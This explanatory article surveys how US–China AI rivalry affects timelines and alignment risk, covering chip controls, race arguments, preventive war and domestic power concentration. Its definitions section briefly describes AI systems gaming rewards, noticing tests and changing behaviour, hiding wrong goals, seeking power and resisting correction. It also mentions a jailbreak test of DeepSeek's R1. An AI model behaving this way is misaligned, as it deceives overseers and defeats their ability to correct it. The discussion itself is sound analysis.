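# Rivalry between the United States and China as a factor in AI timelines and alignment risk

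## What the rivalry is and why it bears on AI risk

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete for AI markets, military advantage and influence over how the rest of the world uses the technology. Since about 2017, many politicians and executives in Washington and Silicon Valley have described this competition as a race. The rivalry matters to the study of AI risk because some researchers expect AI to overtake human abilities, possibly within years, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep such a system under control. If they are right, how the two countries act before such systems arrive could greatly affect the outcome.

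### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. In September 2026 the White House adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), so American officials who use the term may mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. The Chinese state news agency still used "artificial intelligence" when it reported the two countries' agreement to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

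Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and a short timeline means it is expected soon. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The fastest version is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each generation helps build a better one. The loop could include hardware as well as software if AI also helps design chips and manufacture them at scale. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. If takeoff is slow, a country six months behind its rival stays roughly six months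 behind, but if it is fast, those six months could separate a country with AGI from one with superintelligence.

A lead is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. It plays a special role in the rivalry because chips are physical goods, so a government can use export controls to stop them at the border much more easily than it can stop ideas.

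Decisive strategic advantage means a lead in power so large that no rival could resist its holder. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, and others expect spies to pass any advantage to the rival before it can last. Much of the urgency in the debate depends on who is right, since coming second is far less frightening if the winner cannot dominate the loser.

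A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach AGI first. This is narrower than competition, since a country can compete hard to sell AI or put it into factories without racing to AGI.

Alignment risk is the chance that a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct, up to the loss of human control. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Rewarding the right behaviour also does not determine why a system behaves that way, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in Harvard International Review, describes a machine that is trained to pick strawberries but learns to pick the nearest red object, and nobody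 notices the error until it encounters a red pepper.

A strawberry picker with the wrong goal does little harm, but a system much cleverer than its makers could hide that its goal was wrong. Current frontier models can already often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might seek all of them and resist correction, even without hating anyone. How likely this is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

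### How the rivalry developed

Most of the dates below come from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

- 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and asked for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.
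- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Donald Trump returned to office.
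- July 2025: The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), brought no major breakthroughs.

Four of the seven entries are American reports or decisions. This is partly because the source, Transformer, set out to trace an American idea, but it also bears on which country is racing the other.

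The Biden and Trump administrations both spoke of a race with China but meant different things by it. Under Biden, Transformer reports, officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. This implied that the United States should cut off China's supply of chips. Several of Trump's officials rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning.

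### Four routes from rivalry to risk

Rivalry can change the risk from AI in four ways, and arguments about it often go wrong by attending to only one or two.

The rivalry may speed up AI development. Fear of a rival increases spending and weakens the case for regulation, and the faster AI advances, the less time people have to learn how to align it. *A Race to Extinction* adds that weaker models are easier to align than stronger ones, so a number of AI scientists prefer gradual progress, which lets them build safety features into each model before the next arrives. But rivals also try to slow each other down, as with the chip controls. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in August 2026 for steps that speed up American innovation and hold back geopolitical rivals. The two efforts do not simply cancel out, because the first AGI arrives when the leading country builds it. Holding back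 the country in second place changes that date only if the leader slows down in response.

Rivalry may also reduce work on safety, even when it doesn't speed up development. A developer could keep to its schedule and still move its best people from safety research to making the model more capable. Rendall and colleagues assume that AGI is quicker and easier to build if its makers disregard safety, so taking care means losing time, which nobody in a race wants to do. They expect a race to draw money and staff away from safety work, to keep American and Chinese researchers from doing that work together, and to make developers so secretive that the public cannot properly debate the risks. They also point to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several parties takes a step that the others consider unsafe.

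Third, the rivalry could change who builds superintelligence first. Developers and governments differ in how well they understand the danger, so who wins could affect whether the system is aligned. The winner matters even more if alignment succeeds, because an aligned superintelligence does what somebody wants. A government that controlled one could make its rule very hard to end. This is the usual reason for fearing a Chinese victory, though Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly could serve a would-be dictator in the United States.

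Finally, rivalry may affect the chances of agreement and of war. *A Race to Extinction* describes a vicious circle in which a race prevents international agreements, the lack of agreements feeds suspicion, and suspicion speeds up the race. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could lead to war. It hastens the automation of weapons and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that saw its rival on the verge of a decisive advantage might also strike first, as states have done before. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of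 the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status.

Fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties because they were dangerous to each other, and the 2026 agreement on AI incidents is a small step of the same kind between serious competitors.

Rivalry can have these effects even if the race isn't real. In the late 1950s American policymakers believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in nuclear missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap", and they built more missiles of their own to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead.

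A policy can reduce AI risk through one of the four routes and increase it through another. Chip controls, for example, slow China and lengthen the United States' lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of such a lead by using the time for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. If so, restricting China's compute makes American AI development safer. But nothing obliges the United States to use the time that way, and the controls also give Beijing a reason to see AI as a struggle over its future and to distrust any offer of talks. The net result depends on the size of these effects, which nobody has measured well.

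If the leading American company paused for six months to test its newest model, it would probably make the model safer, but it might lose its lead. Whether the pause would be worth that risk depends on how close the next developer is and how careful that developer would be.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known account of the underlying disagreement in a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* He described two frames, or ways of looking at the arrival of PASTA, his name for a process for automating scientific and technological advancement, which can be treated here as AGI.

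In the competition frame, the most important question is who develops advanced AI. On this view, the first country to have it will make many of the crucial decisions about the burst of inventions that follows, so it matters which governments are authoritarian, which understand the stakes and which would use the technology to entrench a single group. People who think this way often want to speed up the developers they trust and often favour an adversarial foreign policy.

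In the caution frame, the top priority is that nobody rushes. Karnofsky ranked the possible outcomes from worst to best: misaligned AI; a world in which several powers control advanced AI and use it to outpace or fight one another; a negotiated settlement; and enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while humanity thought about what it wanted. People in this frame try to build trust between the major powers and discourage investors from putting large sums into AI. Much of what the competition frame recommends looks harmful to them.

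Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He argued that helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than preventing an impersonal disaster, that people are too sure which side is good, and that speeding up a favoured company or country is exciting and lucrative. The point about money has held up. Transformer's history describes many companies that cited China while asking for government contracts or lighter regulation. These requests are evidence about the companies' motives, but they don't show whether the companies were right about China.

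He also saw that the frames do not correspond neatly to favoring faster or slower AI development. Someone concerned only with caution might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a clear enough lead to slow down later. Aschenbrenner made this kind of argument three years later.

Which frame deserves more weight depends largely on how hard alignment is. The winner's nationality matters a great deal if alignment is easy, because the first system will serve whoever built it, but hardly matters if alignment is very hard, because the winner of a hurried race won't control its system. Karnofsky found little help in expert opinion. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95% and were spread out in between.

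There are three views on these questions. The first, closest to the competition frame, is that who builds AGI matters more than how soon it arrives. The second, closest to the caution frame, is that racing is itself the main danger. The third is that the two countries may not be racing to AGI at all, and that the idea of a race comes largely from the United States.

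## The view that who builds it matters more than how fast

Some of the people who care most about who builds AGI are also among those most worried about losing control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made their case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, chiefly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued for a milder version several times since. Their reasoning has five steps:

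1. Advanced AI may give the first country that has it lasting dominance over the others.
2. An authoritarian government with that power would use it to repress its own people and to conquer or coerce other countries.
3. China's government will build advanced AI whether or not the United States slows down.
4. Democracies therefore have to stay ahead.
5. They have to stay well ahead, because only a country with a safe margin can afford to be careful.

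### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years on superintelligence might then give as large an advantage as the coalition had, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

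The war is good evidence that decades of military progress can decide a conflict, but it is no evidence that a year's lead in AI would produce that much progress. That would depend on takeoff speed and on how fast factories can build what the AI designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Amodei relies more on feedback, in which AI helps make smarter AI. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that this might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, but he called this only a possibility. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei speaks of "robust military superiority" where Aschenbrenner speaks of a decisive advantage. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) departs further from Aschenbrenner by rejecting the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

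If the race has no finish line, a country could recover from falling a year behind, and a pause would do less harm. Anthropic still thinks the chance to secure a lead may soon pass. More compute lets a company run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over more of that research.

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to keep a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* separates two uncertainties: whether progress leads to superintelligence or levels off at uneven abilities, and how easily a rival can catch up by copying or stealing. A narrow lead is most likely to be decisive if superintelligence arrives and catching up is hard.

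### What an authoritarian government would do

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would end this dependence. Robots could do the policing, AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent, and no machine would join a coup, so a ruler might stay in power permanently. Anthropic makes the same argument and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to repress ethnic minorities.

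Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he doesn't claim that America has them. He wants to protect the ways free societies find and correct their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but he argues that its record makes it unwise to count on that.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei adds that a balance of power would not remove the danger. If several countries had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, each could still use it to repress its own population, which would have no AI to defend itself with. This creates a difficulty for his own side, because if China gets such AI two years after the United States, people in China still end up living under an AI-enabled dictatorship. An American lead prevents that only if the United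 States uses it to stop China from ever getting such AI or to change how China is governed.

### Whether China would build it anyway

In 2024 Aschenbrenner could not point to an all-out Chinese effort to reach AGI. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognized AGI's importance, and recommended that the United States plan on the assumption that it would. He thought China could then catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, already had one that he estimated was only two to three times worse for the money than those of Nvidia, the leading American designer. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He thought American companies' security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal their algorithms or even a finished model.

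Two years later, Anthropic described Chinese developers as world-class engineers who are short of compute. Anthropic said they stay close to the frontier by getting American chips despite the export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy that model's abilities.

Both accounts make it harder to believe that China would carry on as before if the United States slowed down. If Chinese developers keep up largely by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They would probably still make progress, but more slowly. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, goes further and argues that Aschenbrenner's account of an inevitable struggle helps to cause that struggle.

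### Entente, chip controls and the two scenarios for 2028

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits too. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

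Aschenbrenner would offer China gentler terms than Amodei would. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. A Chinese leader could accept that and stay in power. Amodei's plan might look more like a way to remove the Communist Party, especially as he hopes AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. Under either plan, Beijing would have to trust a promise from a country it could no longer resist.

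Amodei argued that DeepSeek's R1 did not show that the chip controls had failed, even though a Chinese company had come close to American models at low cost. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3, the model R1 was built on, performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and its training cost was roughly in line with that trend. He also argued that cheaper training would not reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

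Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a time. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them probably smuggled. Amodei thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide even $10 billion worth.

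Chinese companies may have obtained many more restricted chips since. A Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips now held by Chinese companies and China's military at $10 billion. At the price per chip that Amodei assumed for DeepSeek, that would be about half a million chips, which is ten times DeepSeek's reported stock but still short of the millions he thought necessary.

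Anthropic's 2026 paper cites newer figures from an analysis of the two companies' plans, in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet American models were estimated to be only several months ahead. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead to smuggling, distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, which the export controls did not cover because they applied to selling chips, not to using them remotely. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it dealt with all of these, but doesn't show how it arrived at that range.

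Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, the United States has acted and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Most of the world uses American AI, and Washington has the leverage to draw Beijing into agreements. In the bad one, American models are still the best, but Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate systems abroad, especially in poorer countries.

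Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition. The US government has nonetheless moved towards some of what Anthropic asked for. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology.

### What the margin is for

Aschenbrenner expects the hardest decisions about safety to come during an intelligence explosion, when there is least time to make them. A developer might need to wait six months for more assurance that it could control its next system, or move a large share of its compute from improving AI to aligning it. A country that was two years ahead could do either and still be first. If the lead were two months, he thinks the United States would almost certainly keep racing.

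He does not expect a treaty to provide the time instead. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A limit on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to build some in secret would dominate. He would therefore negotiate only from a position of strength. He expects strong incentives to strike before the leader pulls away, but hopes a generous offer would persuade China not to.

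A national lead over China doesn't give an American company time to be careful if another is right behind it. In *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that the leading Western developers would have to coordinate to use their lead to work on safety, and fears that competition could push them all to race instead. This is one reason he wants a government project, which he predicted would bring them together by 2027 or 2028.

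Anthropic argues that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. That could well be true, but in Anthropic's good scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, with no mention of developers giving up part of it for extra safety work.

The paper also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around models' safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is evidence about how easily people can misuse the models, but it provides little evidence about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

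### Winning as market share

The Trump administration also wants to win, but David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan measure winning by market share. Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won if its companies held, say, 80% of the world market in five years, and would have made a serious mistake if Huawei did, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan applies the same measure to the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications. Reaching AGI would not end this contest, because a country that is ahead can always lose customers later.

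This view rests on a different forecast. In an August 2025 post, reproduced in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks argued that no developer was pulling away from the rest. He said that five American companies were competing closely and that AI still needed people to set its goals and check its work. He expected many specialised products instead of one superintelligence that captured all the value, though he acknowledged this could change. If he is right, no country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it makes sense to compete as technology companies usually do, by getting as many people as possible to build on their products.

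The two camps agree on exporting American AI to friendly countries, and MeriTalk quotes Sacks saying that advanced chips should not go to adversaries. They disagree most directly about selling China chips that are good but not the best. Krishnan argues that these sales slow Huawei's development by taking revenue from it. Amodei answers that even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares the policy to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

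Krishnan and Amodei could both be right about the effects, and which effect matters more would then depend on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, extra compute for Chinese developers now matters more than Huawei's growth over the next decade. If AGI is fifteen years away, a strong Huawei could be the bigger problem.

Market share is also hard to interpret, because the United States could dominate the market for chips and still lose customers for its models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that Chinese models can spread by running on American chips and cloud services.

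The camps also differ over domestic regulation. Sacks told an interviewer in January 2026 that the United States could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, Fortune (2026) reported. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks used the news to argue for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had warned that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate, and gave this as one reason to want a longer lead.

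### Facts and values

Most of this view's premises are empirical. Evidence could in principle show whether a lead lasts, whether China would continue without American models to copy, and whether a country with time to spare would use it for safety, but for now the answers are mostly forecasts. How the Communist Party would behave with a superintelligence is also a factual question, though nobody can test it in advance.

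The main value judgement is how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with the other things that could go wrong, and people who agree on every fact about China could still disagree about it. Suppose racing made such a dictatorship ten percentage points less likely and human extinction five points more likely. Racing would then be worth it only if the dictatorship would be at least half as bad as extinction.

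Like the competition frame, the argument also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it builds.

### A dictator at home

Others share Rendall and colleagues' worry that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei explains how terrible this power would be and then works to hand it to the American military. Some people who want the United States to win are also worried. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which treats the race as already under way, warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for power this concentrated.

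In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner replies that leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse, because a chief executive might then be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the American military could already seize power, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented it. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and would include allied countries as a further check.

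This reply conflicts with his argument about China. He fears a Chinese superintelligence because robot soldiers would never refuse an order, but American robot soldiers wouldn't either. At home he relies partly on generals refusing orders, which is the kind of check he expects superintelligence to remove. Courts and elections would remain, but a president with a perfectly obedient army might be able to ignore them.

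Amodei takes the objection more seriously. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party in his list of possible threats, and also includes AI companies. Because AI tools need so few people to run them, he thinks governments could get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban its use for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and would make sure that no small group could operate a drone army alone. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and could now use AI to identify disloyal people from the recordings. He therefore supports new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

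Most of these proposals would require Congress to pass laws. Congress would have to act before superintelligence arrives, because a government that already had an obedient army of machines would have little reason to accept limits on it.

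## The view that racing is itself the main danger

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to get far enough ahead of China to be careful without losing its lead. Other researchers think that trying to build such a lead would itself create most of the danger.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that people who favour racing already make, and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, even over a nuclear power, and the second is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Without the first assumption there is much less to win, and without the second China has no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard a superintelligence would be to control. They object to a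 national project to build superintelligence before anyone else does, not to the United States staying ahead in AI generally.

### From the case for racing to three dangers

If the United States started such a project and China expected it to succeed, China could try to stop it with a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles. Nuclear weapons protect China because an attacker would risk losing its own cities. An American superintelligence that removed this protection would leave China permanently at the mercy of the United States. Attacking the project might start a nuclear war, but doing nothing would mean certain defeat. A state that puts its survival first could therefore reasonably choose to attack, and would have to do so before the system was ready. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who had fallen behind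 regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a Chinese attack. China might not realize what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might hide the project, but China could probably detect its data centres, electricity use and researchers' movements. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. That would require a very close race, which would leave neither side the extra time for safety that a lead is meant to provide. Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, the United States won't get far ahead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

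The first way out is more plausible than Katzke and Futerman allow. A Chinese company might come close to building superintelligence for commercial reasons while leaders in Beijing paid little attention, and the United States might want to build it first, before those leaders noticed. A government could also believe in superintelligence enough to pay for it but not enough to risk a nuclear war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In their view, this makes a preventive war less likely but also leads policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control.

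If the United States avoids a war, it ends up with a system that can defeat the armed forces of every great power. Losing control of that system would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control is also more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. A decisive system would therefore probably have improved very fast, perhaps because AI was doing the research. Safety methods that worked on one version might fail on a much stronger one, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

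Even if the United States avoids a war and keeps control of its AI, it could still end up with a dictator. Katzke and Futerman think racing makes this more likely, because the builders would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving no time to figure out how courts and voters could hold them to account.

A country has to avoid all three dangers to win anything worth having. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the odds, but if the dangers were independent and a country had an 80% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only about a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

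### If superintelligence is only moderately decisive

Many people who want the United States to win expect something less than total dominance. If the winner gained a large advantage that others could still resist, China would have less reason to attack. An AI system that escaped control would be less able to overpower everyone, and slower progress would leave more time for safety work. But the benefits of winning would also be smaller, so whether racing makes sense depends on whether the benefits or the dangers shrink more.

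*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate roughly how bad a catastrophe would have to be before neither of two states would gain by breaking a mutual pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the formula gives a loss about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. When the winner's advantage is 70% as large, the required loss falls to about 0.8 times that value. A less decisive technology therefore makes a pause easier to keep.

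But Roussel and colleagues keep the risk from racing at 15% in both cases, whereas Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk depends on how decisive the technology is. If an escaped system did less than half as much harm in the second case, a pause would be harder to keep than before. So the claim that racing is self-defeating is much stronger if superintelligence is decisive. If it is only moderately decisive, racing could be either unwise or reasonable.

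Governments also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival that took this literally might attack to prevent an American victory, even if that victory would not have been decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would bring dominance. A country might need to be fifteen generations ahead rather than one, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. This objection weakens the case for fearing preventive war, because a country has less reason to attack if it doesn't expect its rival to dominate it.

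### How a race makes AI less safe

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, group the dangers differently. They warn that the United States could be overtaken, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of AI. The first is a danger because only one country can win, and if the United States provokes China into racing, the winner might be China. The third differs from the other two because it could leave no human government in charge.

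Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan for avoiding these dangers assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want safety rules, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

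Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain most clearly why speed matters. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in safety research, before a stronger one replaces it. A race also leaves fewer people working on safety during that time.

Supporters of racing are partly right that slower AI progress would slow alignment research, since researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the work. But researchers would still have longer with each generation. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, which helps only if a developer can stop when the results are bad. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop may release a model even after tests show it is dangerous.

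Alignment would not remove every danger, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe four other ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Someone could use an aligned AI to seize power.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions could build up until society collapsed.
- Competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer had control.

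Preventing these would take laws, treaties and new institutions, which governments can't speed up as easily as research. The secrecy of a race would make this even harder.

Neither rival benefits if the other loses control of its AI, so both would suffer if they stopped working together on safety. The unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome, also gets worse as the number of developers grows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

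Even careful developers can build a dangerous system by mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging such a system to be safe, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them built it. This could happen without a race, but racing makes it worse by giving the more cautious developers a reason to follow the one that goes ahead.

### Better dead than Red

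Fear of a rival might also change how much risk leaders accept. In the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Eric Schmidt also led the 2021 commission on AI.

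They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of that at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high, and if several countries each took such a risk, the total risk would be higher.

A slogan is weak evidence of what leaders will do, but the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government accepts a 10% risk of losing control without being reckless. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 90% chance of keeping control. If it held back, there would be a 20% chance that China built it, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that considered those two outcomes equally bad would build, because a 10% chance of disaster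 is better than 20%. Compton, by contrast, said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call that position extreme and don't expect governments to share it.

### If the other side races anyway

As the example suggests, the best reply to the arguments above is that one country's restraint doesn't stop the other. If the United States pauses and China continues, the world still faces most of the danger, and the United States has less say in what happens. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

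Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can still retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that building a superintelligence amounts to using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how two countries can get stuck in a position where neither can slow down alone without losing out, though both would gain by slowing down together.

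In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs like these and revise them as their argument proceeds. The numbers are illustrative and mainly show which outcomes a country prefers.

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
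|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

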